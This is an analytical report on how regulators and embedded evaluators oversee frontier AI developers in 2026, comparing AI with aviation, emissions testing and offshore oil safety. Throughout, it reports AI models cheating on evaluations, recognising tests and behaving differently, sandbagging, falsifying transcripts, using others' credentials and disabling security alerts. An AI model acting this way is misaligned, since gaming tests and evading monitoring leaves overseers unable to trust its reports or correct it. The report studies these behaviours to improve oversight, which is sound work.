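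OpenAI has gone only part of the way. It signed agreements with Apollo and three other organisations. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site reviewing how well the company's own tests detect behaviour such as deception. METR will carry out two assessments. In the first, it will look for dangerous behaviour that those tests missed, and Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that it can decide for itself what to investigate. In the second, it will examine whether OpenAI's systems would detect such behaviour, but the scope was still under discussion. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR would have a narrower scope than it had proposed in October.

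Goodfire, the fourth organisation, develops tools for seeing what happens inside a model. It will use them to help OpenAI correct unwanted behaviour during training. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes OpenAI's researchers as the main audience for Goodfire's work. This work may make the models safer, but a firm that helps correct a model is not well placed to judge independently whether the correction worked.

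The restrictions on conversation matter most for an account of oversight based on trust. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation. Boeing's designees worked under a similar rule when they had doubts about the MAX. Such a rule is most likely to silence an engineer with a vague worry, because she would have to tell her employer about it before she knew whether it was worth raising.

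Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses Apollo's right to explain publicly what limits it worked under. That right lets readers discount a reassuring conclusion if Apollo could not see the relevant evidence, although they still wouldn't know what the evidence would have shown. Apollo also says that OpenAI agreed not to withhold information merely because it was unfavourable. OpenAI says that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors, since nobody was forcing OpenAI to admit them, but concludes, correctly on the published terms, that the programme does not meet Altman's commitment.

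Even METR's team at Anthropic is small for the job. Anthropic compared the arrangement to the resident examiners that regulators place in large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs replies that banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of established procedure behind them, and that six people will spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. His firm sells AI security services, so he has an interest in the matter, but the three investigators at OpenAI had the same difficulty. Bank examiners and the inspectors at American nuclear plants also have a legal right to be there, whereas METR is at Anthropic because Anthropic agreed to it.

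### Talking, testing and building

AI overseers need different kinds of expertise for different tasks. The record in late 2026 therefore only partly supports the idea, which Downer's account of aviation might suggest, that they mainly need to talk fluently with developers.

Few overseers have current contributory expertise in building the most capable models. The former laboratory researchers at the institutes had it when they left, but they can't keep in practice because no public institute has the computing power to train a frontier model. Collins's knowledge of gravitational-wave physics took about ten years to go out of date. AI developers replace their leading models several times a year, so the knowledge of someone who left a laboratory in 2023 may already be outdated. Such a person's remaining expertise is closer to referred expertise.

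Contributory expertise in testing models is much more common. The staff of the British institute, METR and Apollo design evaluations, run them and find faults in other people's, so their expertise is more than interactional. They resemble the statisticians at the American medicines regulator. When METR traced the random messages back to their authors, it was checking for itself whether the evidence was complete, instead of deciding whether to trust the engineer who supplied it.

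The comparison with medicines is also limited, because a trial of a painkiller measures what the regulator wants to know, which is whether patients get better, while a test of an AI model measures what the model does in the test. The evaluator still has to judge whether the model would do the same elsewhere.

Overseers depend on interactional expertise to learn about anything inside a company that isn't measured by a score, such as which internal test worried people, whether staff follow the monitoring rules, and why a team chose one data set over another. The lawyers and policy specialists at the EU AI Office also need it to recognise when a developer's answer to an information request is technically true but incomplete. They can call on colleagues with technical training and on a scientific panel of independent experts, which can alert the office to a risk.

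The claim that AI governance relies mainly on interactional expertise is wrong about who tests the models, but more accurate about how outsiders learn what a company knows. Hiring more former researchers would strengthen the testing, but it would do less to help an institute learn what is happening inside a company, because former employees lose their access when they leave.

### Too many technologists?

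Some critics think governments already rely too much on technologists. Mittelsteadt (2023), himself a computer scientist, argues in *The Crisis of Technical Deference in AI Policy* that because AI affects medicine, transport, jobs and copyright, overseeing it requires people who understand those fields. He counts 22 technologists, academic computer scientists and Silicon Valley executives on the White House's National AI Advisory Committee, and only four members from other backgrounds.

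Mittelsteadt's best example is a task force that planned a national supply of computing power and data for AI researchers. Congress required its 12 leaders to be technical experts, and they concentrated on designing a product because that was what they knew how to do. Their 104-page final report described in detail how to run the service but had only two paragraphs on the problem the service was meant to solve, that high costs shut out competitors and academics. He says market research shows that computing costs are usually not a substantial barrier. Whether or not he is right, an economist would probably have asked if they were.

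He was writing in August 2023, before the British and American institutes existed, and mostly about advisory bodies. He accepts that most government bodies have too little technical capacity. His complaint is therefore compatible with wanting more people who can test models, provided they don't also decide which questions matter. Jasanoff objected to the idea of a core set on similar grounds.

Technical background and industry interest are also easy to confuse. Von Knebel describes the expert group that drafted the EU's ethics guidelines for AI, which had only four ethicists among its 52 members. The group removed proposed red lines on autonomous weapons and the surveillance of citizens, and one participant complained of its "extreme industrial weight". The group had too few people with no commercial stake in the result, and more independent computer scientists might have resisted the companies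 just as well as more ethicists.

In some fields, knowing how an AI system is used matters as much as knowing how the model works. An expert in language models, for example, would not know how many missed tumours are too many. By early 2025 the US medicines regulator had authorised over 1,250 medical devices that use AI, 76 per cent of them in radiology, according to Rost. Its reviewers can still assess most of these because the programs are narrow and the evidence is clinical. But the regulator had not authorised any device based on generative AI, which produces text or images. This suggests that sector knowledge alone may not be enough to assess the next generation of products.

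The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Policy and Practice on AI’s Frontier* proposes that agencies keep their specialists in finance, food or energy and hire AI engineers to work beside them. John Nay and Troy Paredes, who wrote it, work for an AI company, and they expect the engineers to make agencies more comfortable with changing rules that hinder AI. The engineers could equally help agencies see where rules need to be stricter.

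People affected by a technology also know things that neither group does, as the AIDS activists showed. None of the embedded evaluators announced in 2026 represents such people. The staff of Hugging Face, for example, were better placed than anyone at OpenAI to say how the attack had harmed them, but the investigation's questions were about the agents' behaviour.

Lawyers can use the courts to compel answers, whereas METR's investigators could only ask for them. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", and blamed a culture that put growth ahead of safety. He still has to prove this. But a court can order a company to produce documents and make its employees testify under oath, including employees the company would not have chosen to put forward.

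## Where does interactional expertise run out for advanced AI?

Rost writes that AI governance today relies on interactional expertise, and that this expertise starts to run out with the most capable models. He sees this as a limit for everyone who oversees AI by talking to its developers. A court faces a similar limit. It can make an OpenAI employee answer questions under oath, but she can explain the models only as well as she understands them.

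### Six kinds of opacity

Rost compared six arrangements for governing AI and found a different obstacle to oversight in each. He calls these obstacles forms of opacity:

| Kind of opacity | The obstacle | Rost's example | Does disclosure solve it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary | A company keeps understandable information secret | Sentencing software | Yes |
| Complexity | The agency has more to review than it can handle | AI medical devices | Partly |
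| Regulatory | Standards bodies turn words such as "fairness" into technical rules without democratic authority | EU AI Act | Partly |
| Epistemic | Nobody has a reliable way to verify the thing in question | Nuclear inspection as a model for AI | No |
| Adversarial | The system detects a test and changes its behaviour | UK AI Security Institute | No |
| Self-referential | The developer sets the standards, runs the tests and interprets the results | Voluntary commitments | No |

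Epistemic opacity is the least obvious of these limits. Nuclear inspectors can count a country's centrifuges and measure the isotopes in its uranium. People have proposed a similar inspection agency for AI, but its inspectors would have nothing comparable to count. They could confirm that a model has an ability by testing it, but a failed test wouldn't prove that the model lacks the ability.

Rost separates adversarial and self-referential opacity from other kinds because in both, whatever is being examined can respond to the examination. A sentencing program works the same way before and after a court reads its code, but a model that recognises a test may behave differently because of it. Rost thinks ordinary transparency stops working for these two kinds, although he also judges that disclosure doesn't solve epistemic opacity, which he doesn't include with them.

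He gives interactional expertise only two sentences and doesn't explain how a model that games a test would undermine a conversation between an official and an engineer. The effect is indirect, because the engineer's confidence comes partly from such tests. If they mislead her, she will mislead the official in good faith, as Teal could have done about MCAS. Self-referential opacity is a different problem, because a legislature can end it by giving an outside body power over developers, even if nobody understands the models any better.

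Rost offers his findings as hypotheses. He devised the framework and made all the ratings himself, and one of his six cases, nuclear inspection, is only an analogy. He judged voluntary commitments strained or failing on all six of his criteria, sentencing software on three and the American medicines regulator on only one. He concedes that the age of the institutions would explain this pattern about as well as the capability of the AI, since the medicines regulator dates from 1906 and the commitments from 2023.

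Aviation offers another way to test his claim about expertise. Downer's account of the FAA depends on at least five conditions, though he does not list them:

- The makers understand their product.
- The core set has reached closure on the important questions.
- Outsiders can hear what the specialists say to one another.
- The knowledge is in people, so conversation can reach it.
- The product behaves in tests as it does in use.

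### Do the makers understand their product?

An engineer who designs a fan blade chooses its shape and alloy, but AI developers have less direct control over what they make. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". A developer chooses the data, the structure of the network and the training procedure. The procedure then adjusts billions of numbers to improve the outputs, and nobody writes the rules that the finished model follows.

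Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal calculations. By 2026 they could find patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts, trace some of the steps a model takes in particular tasks, and alter its behaviour by strengthening or weakening a pattern. They could also sometimes detect what ordinary tests missed. In one experiment, researchers trained models to hide a harmful behaviour that survived safety training and did not appear in standard tests. Another team then detected it from the models' internal activity.

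But Barez and colleagues report that many behaviours remain unexplained, and that the most detailed methods can require too many resources to use on frontier models. Tools that work well on familiar inputs can fail on unfamiliar ones. Researchers also disagree about what would count as understanding a network, since several explanations may fit the same behaviour.

Researchers often study a model by training a simpler network to reproduce its internal activity and then examining that network instead. Two networks can produce the same output in different ways, so finding no sign of deception in the copy doesn't rule it out in the original. An official told that researchers "looked inside the model and found nothing" should ask which network they looked inside. She can ask that without being able to do the research herself, but she needs to have spent time with people who do it.

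Developers often learn what a model will do by watching it. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes an OpenAI agent that a user had told not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent applied the instruction to the monitoring system's notifications too, and switched off security alerts. An engineer could explain this mistake afterwards, but would have struggled to list such mistakes in advance.

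Neither aircraft engineers nor AI developers can foresee everything, but aircraft engineers can draw on long experience of aircraft in service. AI developers lack a good theory of their product, and they replace their models too quickly to build up a long record of it. Their engineers still know a great deal about which training methods tend to work and what has gone wrong before. But they can't reliably predict what a new model will do in an unfamiliar situation, which is what an official most needs to know.

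### Have the specialists reached closure?

METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes successfully half the time. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure this for GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model whose copies later helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. It detected more cheating than it had with any other public model tested in the same way. In some runs, the model put code in its intermediate answers to reveal the hidden tests. In another task, it extracted source code that described the expected answer.

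The estimate depended on how METR scored these runs:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR considered none of these figures robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, relying on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion may well be right, but the evidence was indirect, and some of it came from the company under review.

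The choice of tasks also affects the estimates. When METR updated its task suite in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent, while its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent (METR, 2026).

Specialists also find it hard to predict how fast models will improve. Using data up to April 2026, one group of researchers forecast models' time horizon on problems they had to solve without writing out their reasoning. The group predicted that it might pass seven minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. By September, the group's rough estimate for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was already 15 to 40 minutes, according to *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*. Astra came so close to the top score that the researchers could say confidently only that its time horizon was between eight minutes and an hour.

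Longer forecasts differ even more. In a survey the Forecasting Research Institute published in June 2026, the median expert expected artificial general intelligence in 2050, assuming it arrives this century. Its definition was demanding, requiring AI to outperform nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. A month earlier, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had estimated a roughly 60 per cent chance that an AI system would build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. These are different events, so both forecasts could prove right, but an official deciding how urgently to write rules would draw very different conclusions from each.

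AI specialists are still debating what should count as success, whereas bird-strike specialists, despite their own disagreements, agree on what a broken blade looks like. Closure is therefore weaker than in aviation, especially on the largest questions. Fluency is still useful, because an official can learn about this debate by talking to the specialists, and that should stop her from treating the 11-hour figure as a fact.

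### Can outsiders hear the talk?

Downer cites the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's finding that engineers who tested American ballistic missiles privately doubted how well the tests predicted the way the missiles would perform in operation. Officials need to hear doubts like these, but in AI the companies largely control who hears them. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reported in November 2026 that much of the testing still happened inside the companies developing the models.

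METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the report before publication. OpenAI could legally block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR says it understood the review to be a check for confidential material and did not change its conclusions because of it. It also warns that the public should not rely on the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

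Confidentiality is a smaller problem for a regulator than for the public. Aircraft makers share their trade secrets with the FAA, and an AI company may tell an outsider more under a confidentiality agreement than it otherwise would. The greater difficulty is that the company decides who gets such an agreement, and most officials lack the kind of long relationships that FAA engineers can have with the same designees.

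Staff who leave can say more, within limits. In 2024 journalists revealed that, under OpenAI's exit agreements, departing employees could lose equity they had already earned if they criticised the company. OpenAI said it had never taken anyone's equity back, and released most former employees from the restriction. Rost notes that when OpenAI dissolved its team for controlling very advanced AI that year, and senior safety researchers left, no outside body had a way to demand an explanation. NDTV reported in September 2026 that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had resigned and warned that AI could kill everyone. An official can't tell from a warning like that which record to request, even if it is sincere and well informed.

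Outsiders can hear some of the talk among AI researchers. Researchers move between companies, publish papers and talk to friends elsewhere, and Anthropic has encouraged its staff to speak freely to METR's embedded team. But this access depends heavily on the companies' permission. A government could improve access by law, unlike the makers' limited understanding of their systems.

### Does the knowledge stay in people?

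Regulators can learn from conversation because the people who made a decision usually remember something about it. A Boeing employee could have told the FAA about the test pilot's slow response to MCAS, even if no document mentioned it. If AI systems do more of the work, there may be no employee who can tell a regulator such things.

In *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had written over 80 per cent of the code it merged into its systems in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. In September the company said that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from under 1 per cent in February. Both figures are Anthropic's own, and the second is based on ratings made by its own models.

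The figure for code is less dramatic than it sounds, because it doesn't measure who decided what the code should do. An engineer who asks Claude for a program and checks the result may understand it well. The research figure is more relevant to an official's problem, because whoever leads a project also chooses which ideas to drop, and a human supervisor may remember the result without having known about the alternatives.

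AI agents leave records that can be more complete than a person's memory. But the investigators at OpenAI had far more transcripts than they could read, and agents had falsified parts of some of them. An official could also question the model. It would probably answer fluently, but this would be a poor guide to whether the answer was true, because a model's account of its reasoning can leave things out. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) point out in *EvalDetectBench* that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning.

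According to Anthropic's figures, people still led about three-quarters of its research in August, so the condition holds for now. It may not hold for much longer if the share led by Claude keeps rising as it did over those six months.

### Does the product behave the same when tested?

Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software could detect the official laboratory test from clues such as steering wheel position and engine running time. The software turned the emission controls fully on during the test and reduced them on the road. In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University drove two Volkswagens on the road with portable instruments on board. One emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides and the other 5 to 20 times, although both had passed in the laboratory.

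Californian and federal officials then discussed with Volkswagen, for more than a year, the difference that the road test had exposed. The officials knew the subject well, but the discussions achieved little, as the company's engineers kept giving them false technical explanations. Volkswagen confessed in September 2015 because the regulators threatened not to certify its 2016 diesel models without a proper explanation.

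AI models can also tell tests from real use, though nobody wrote software for that purpose. Li and colleagues, two of whom work at Britain's AI Security Institute, asked 12 models to judge which of 746 records came from tests (413) and which from real use (333). They scored each model by the probability that it would rate a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen record of real use. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect judge 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

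The researchers asked the models directly, so the scores measure an ability, not how often a model thinks about tests without being asked or whether its behaviour changes when it does.

Evidence on behaviour is mixed. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compares how six models behaved in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations in real use. Infobae describes a comparison of whether the models heeded warnings, with real cases taken from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Unlike Volkswagen's cars, all six models did worse in the test than in real use, by between 10 and 37 percentage points.

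In a further experiment, Hsu and Arnesen found that telling a model it was being tested made no significant difference. Telling it what the test measured did change the results significantly, in one direction when the stated purpose was correct and in the opposite direction when it was wrong. The models' own guesses seemed to have a similar effect. Runs in which the model correctly guessed that the test was about heeding warnings succeeded 61 per cent of the time, compared with 23 per cent when it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions planted in its material. The tests only approximately matched the real cases, and outsiders can't easily repeat the study because OpenAI holds the records.

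Other researchers have found models that do behave better when told they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026), a blogger who tests AI models, added a line to a task saying that it was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The share of runs in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while the share for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, barely moved, from 57 to 53 per cent. The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

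Fadelli, in *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched*, describes a larger study of ten older models. The models' willingness to follow a rule differed by 5 to 50 percentage points depending on whether the researchers suggested that someone might be monitoring the answers. By contrast, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research by Knecht and colleagues, who found that saying they are being tested has little effect on what reasoning models do.

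These results suggest that a test can make a model's behaviour look better or worse than it is elsewhere, by an amount that varies from one model to the next. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to assess how well a frontier model's behaviour matched its developer's intentions, because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable.

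Improved results can be hard to interpret. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating was so obvious, because it suggested that OpenAI would notice worse behaviour too. If later models misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, since training could have taught them to avoid detection. METR says nobody can check this through ordinary pre-release testing without deep access to the developer's internal systems.

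Volkswagen's case was easier than advanced AI in three ways. Anyone could drive the cars on a public road, whereas the records of how people use an AI model belong to its developer. The researchers only had to measure a few gases, but OpenAI says it wants its models to behave as intended "across far more situations than we can ever test", in a statement reproduced in RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ*. Because engineers had written the cheating software, a competent reader of the source code could have found it.

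The last difference suggests a correction to Rost's line. Volkswagen's software behaved differently when tested, but disclosing its code would have solved the problem. An overseer is in real difficulty when a system behaves differently under test and nobody can read how it does so. Many frontier models fit that description, so this condition fails too, at least for anyone who has test results but no evidence from real use.

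### What outsiders can do with a copy

Outsiders can test an AI model in ways that nobody can test an aircraft. A bird-strike test may destroy an engine, but a model is software, so testers with access can run thousands of copies at once. By the arithmetic that engineers use for aircraft, three million runs without a failure would show with 95 per cent confidence that a model fails less than once in a million runs. If a short task cost one cent to run, this would cost $30,000.

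The calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use. Suppose a model misbehaves in one real task in 1,000, but recognises nine out of ten tests as tests and never misbehaves in those. Testers would then see one failure in 10,000 runs, and running more tests would make them more confident in the wrong figure.

Testers can still learn from practice because some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produced. Anyone with enough computing power can then run such a model, alter it and examine its insides. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2025 that the best of these open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. They also show some of the same behaviour as closed ones. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can detect when they are being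 evaluated.

Outsiders with access to a model's internals have already made progress on evaluation awareness. Researchers found internal signs of it in one of Meta's open-weight Llama models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes another experiment, in which a team trained a model to act differently whenever it recognised a test. By adjusting the model's internal activity, the team could make it behave in tests as it did with real users.

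This is contributory expertise in testing, and it doesn't depend on a developer's willingness to talk. Li and colleagues used this expertise to find a flaw in earlier measurements of evaluation awareness. The models' guesses depended partly on which company's model had produced the record they were reading, and this could change which model ranked first. Someone who only talked to developers would probably not have found this flaw.

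Practice on open-weight models doesn't fully prepare testers for the newest closed ones. Fable 5.2 apparently responded to a test in a way its immediate predecessor did not, so testers who practice on models even a few months behind could be studying the wrong problem.

### Do developers want what the public wants?

When officials can't check a product themselves, they rely more on its maker wanting it to be safe. Aircraft makers reportedly wanted this because crashes could ruin them. AI developers have a similar reason to prevent everyday failures, since few customers would pay for an agent that deletes their files. They also publish some unflattering results. Infobae reports that OpenAI's own audits found models using other people's credentials and fabricating records without telling the user.

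Companies' interests diverge more from the public's over rare and severe harms. An airline's passengers are its customers, but an AI model may harm people who never used it, as happened to Hugging Face, and the harm may be hard to trace. Rost argues that competition erodes voluntary commitments, because when one company weakens its safety standards, the others face pressure to follow. His example is Anthropic, which revised its safety policy in May 2025 in ways that outside observers thought weakened it. No outside body could object or demand an explanation.

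AI developers have not yet been through anything like the DC-10's commercial failure, so nobody knows how strongly the fear of such a failure would restrain them. They may care about safety as much as Boeing did, and Boeing's interests were not perfectly aligned with the public's either.

### Fluency without reliable answers

Frontier models fail two of the five conditions. Their makers can't reliably predict what they will do in unfamiliar situations, and the models may not behave in tests as they do in use. Two other conditions, closure and access to experts' talk, are met less fully than in aviation. The fifth is mostly met, because most of the knowledge is still in people. Rost is therefore broadly right that interactional expertise runs out for frontier models, though his own cases could not show this.

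The two failures are worse together. Engineers can usually test a product they don't fully understand, or rely on their understanding when they distrust a test. AI developers often can't do either with much confidence, so a regulator may learn little about a model from even an honest engineer's assurance.

Fluency still helps officials find out what an assurance is based on. If an engineer says that a new model is safer than the last one, an official can ask whether the evidence comes from real use or only from tests, how often the model recognised those tests as tests, and what it appeared to treat them as measuring. These questions are useful even if the engineer replies that nobody has checked.

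## What can a regulator do where its understanding runs out?

An official who asks good questions about a new model may find that nobody has the answers, but she still has to decide whether the company can release it. Her agency can build its own technical skill, appoint people inside the company, license outside assessors, or make the developer argue that the model is safe. It can also use powers that don't depend on understanding the model, such as ordering a halt.

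### Building and breaking models in government

Governments can hire people who know how to train models and give them models to practise on. Britain's AI Security Institute took this approach in an experiment on "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes how one team trained five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions, and a second team tried to identify those models.

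The second team could not do so reliably. Questioning a model from outside failed when the model imitated a weaker one well, and examining its internal activity gave inconsistent results. Further training on correct answers brought out the hidden ability, but it sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been hiding ability.

An agency that has done this work knows, without having to take a developer's word for it, that a model's poor score on a test of dangerous skills is weak evidence that the model is safe, and that the agency's testers need permission to retrain a model as well as question it.

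Experiments like this are affordable because they use existing models. Training a frontier model costs far more. Isambard-AI, the public supercomputer that Britain opened in Bristol in 2025, cost about £225 million and has 5,448 Nvidia chips. The developer xAI opened a cluster of 100,000 chips in 2024. A government that wanted experience of frontier training would have to spend many times what Isambard-AI cost, and keep spending to keep up with developers.

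Borrowing staff is cheaper. On secondment, an engineer works for the agency for a year or two and then returns to the company. Von Knebel describes schemes in Britain, Singapore and Canada, whose government aims to bring 50 outside leaders from technology, finance and other fields into the public service. He warns that temporary experts can make an agency more dependent on industry if it doesn't also build its own capacity. If the only person who can rerun a test returns to the company under review, the agency loses that skill and the company gains someone who knows how the agency tests. The agency could keep the skill by having a permanent official learn to run the test before the engineer leaves, but the company would still gain the engineer's knowledge of the agency's methods.

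Gillian Hadfield, who studies law and regulation, and Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder whose forecast appeared earlier, doubt that hiring will be enough. In *Regulatory Markets* (2026), they argue that even excellent engineers in government would lack the incentives and support to invent new methods of oversight. The sandbagging experiment counts against the strongest version of this claim because a public institute led it, but one experiment doesn't show that governments can keep up with developers.

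In-house expertise mainly closes the interpretation gap. It can't tell an agency what a company's staff have seen and not reported.

### Appointing a designee inside a developer

The Boeing employees designated to act for the FAA knew about weaknesses in the 737 MAX that the FAA never heard about. If employees at an AI developer had a similar role, the regulator would need direct access to what they know.

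Suppose a law required a regulator's approval before a developer released a frontier model or gave it wide access to the company's own systems. The regulator could authorise some of the developer's engineers to make specific findings on its behalf. These engineers might confirm that the safety tests used the version of the model that the company plans to release, that the testers tried hard to bring out dangerous abilities, or that automated monitoring covers every internal use. The regulator itself would decide whether the remaining risk was acceptable and examine any new kind of training.

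The company could nominate candidates, since it knows who understands the work, but the regulator's own engineers would interview them and choose. Those engineers would have to be good enough to recognise a weak candidate, so designees can't replace expertise in government.

Pay is harder to arrange, because AI researchers often own shares in their employer. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, and the company has filed papers for a stock-market listing (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). A designee whose shares might fall if a release were delayed would have a strong reason to overlook problems. The regulator could instead pay designees in cash from a levy on all developers. Twenty designees at $1 million each would cost $20 million a year, which is little for companies of this size. Designees would also have to sell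 the shares they already held, and many good candidates would refuse.

The regulator could end a designee's appointment whenever it lost confidence in them. The company, however, would need the regulator's consent to dismiss a designee or cut their pay during the appointment and for a few years afterwards. Without the later protection, a manager could wait until the appointment ended and then retaliate.

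The regulator could speak privately to every designee each month and ask each of them what had changed, which result had surprised them, and what they would delay the release to check. Managers would then find it harder to tell who had raised a concern. A right to telephone the regulator would not be enough, because a call may identify the person who made it.

Designees would close more of the information gap than most outsiders could, because they would be present when plans changed. But, like Teal with MCAS, they could not warn of a danger they did not know about.

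### Licensing competing assessors

Hadfield and Clark want private firms to do most of the detailed regulation, under public control. Their proposal works as follows:

1. The government decides what outcome it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars.
2. It licenses several private assessors that can show their methods achieve that outcome.
3. Each developer must buy the services of a licensed assessor, but it can choose which one and can switch.
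4. The assessor sets technical requirements, tests the developer's systems and, with the government's authority, can impose fines.
5. The government audits the results and can suspend or revoke an assessor's licence.

The proposal is meant to attract private investment into better testing methods, while elected governments still decide how much risk is acceptable. Hadfield and Clark apply it to the risk that terrorists might use a frontier model to make biological weapons. The assessors would be red-teaming companies, which attack a model to find its weaknesses. A public expert group would license companies whose work justified "high confidence" that a model could resist the best known attacks, and would decide over time what "high confidence" required.

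Developers have a reason to choose the most lenient assessor. Hadfield and Clark reply that assessors would compete on cost and efficiency but not on results, because one that missed the government's target would lose its licence. Rivals would also have a reason to expose cheating. How well this works depends on how likely a lenient assessor is to be caught. If leniency would earn an assessor an extra $10 million and its licence is worth $100 million, leniency pays unless it carries more than a 10 per cent chance of losing the licence.

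That chance could be high for self-driving cars, since a government can count the accidents among each assessor's customers. But nobody can count the biological attacks that a lax assessor nearly allowed, so the expert group would have to judge the assessors' methods, which takes people who understand them. Hadfield and Clark accept that the government would still need technical staff and a robust budget. They cite the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis and the FAA's oversight of Boeing as warnings against neglecting the intermediaries that governments rely on.

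A government could get some evidence of how well assessors perform by borrowing the method of the sandbagging experiment. Its staff could plant flaws in test models, give the models to every licensed assessor and publish how many flaws each one found. An assessor that found only two in ten could lose its licence before any disaster happened. The test would not measure how well assessors find kinds of flaws that the government's staff had not imagined.

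The small size of the market is a more basic problem. Hadfield and Clark suggest that a government might have to watch only five or ten assessors instead of 1,000 AI companies. But there are fewer frontier developers than there would be assessors, so adding assessors would give the government more firms to watch. Hadfield and Clark concede that competition is hard to sustain when only two or three companies build a type of AI. Clark works for Anthropic, which would be one of the assessors' customers. This is a reason to examine the proposal closely, though the proposal would also add to Anthropic's costs.

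Britain once had something close to this market in offshore oil. After the drilling rig Sea Gem was lost in the North Sea, the government appointed six certifying authorities in 1971 to judge whether each installation was fit for use. Operators chose and paid them, and the Department of Energy audited their work. *Offshore critical barrier identification; management of their continuing suitability and their verification* (Potter and Holroyd, 2017) reports that the authorities soon needed guidance, partly because designers had used methods from the Gulf of Mexico without allowing for conditions in the North Sea, and too many structures suffered metal fatigue. The department had to publish that guidance and pay for the research behind it. Even then, one floating installation operated without equipment to detect cracks through its critical supports, although its designers had told the operator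 that it needed this equipment.

Potter and Holroyd work for the present regulator and don't compare strict authorities with lenient ones, so we can't tell from their account whether operators sought out the lenient ones. It does show that the government had to supply much of the knowledge that Hadfield and Clark expect a market to produce. Competition also declined, as mergers and market pressure left four main firms doing the equivalent work.

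### Making the developer argue its case

In July 1988 an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people. After a public inquiry, Britain began requiring every offshore installation to have a safety case, a written argument, supported by evidence, that it is safe enough to operate. The operator identifies the ways a major accident could happen, lists the equipment that would prevent or limit it, and sets a standard for each item. It also appoints an independent verifier to check that the equipment meets the standard. No installation can operate until the regulator has accepted its case.

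A regulator that doesn't know where all the dangers are can require companies to find and manage their own risks. The American pipeline regulator does this alongside its other rules. The Transportation Research Board's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018) explains that pipelines vary so much in design and surroundings that the agency could not identify every hazard itself. But operators might treat the duty as paperwork, and inspectors need judgement to recognise when they do.

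Britain's Health and Safety Executive ran a pilot project to improve how its inspectors examine these arguments. Specialists from several disciplines read an installation's safety case and looked for unusual hazards, recent changes and gaps in the reasoning. They met twice to compare their findings and chose two or three possible accidents to pursue. Inspectors then put open-ended questions to the operator and the verifier, and followed each hazard from the document to the equipment meant to control it.

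Potter and Holroyd report that verifiers did not always have an up-to-date view of that connection. The jack-up rig Interocean 2 illustrates the danger. Its stability calculations may have been sound, but they assumed a generic accident, a collision with a ship. The rig instead sank under tow because shifting cargo sheared off vents on the deck and let in water. Potter and Holroyd say the new method of inspection paid "real dividends", but give no figures.

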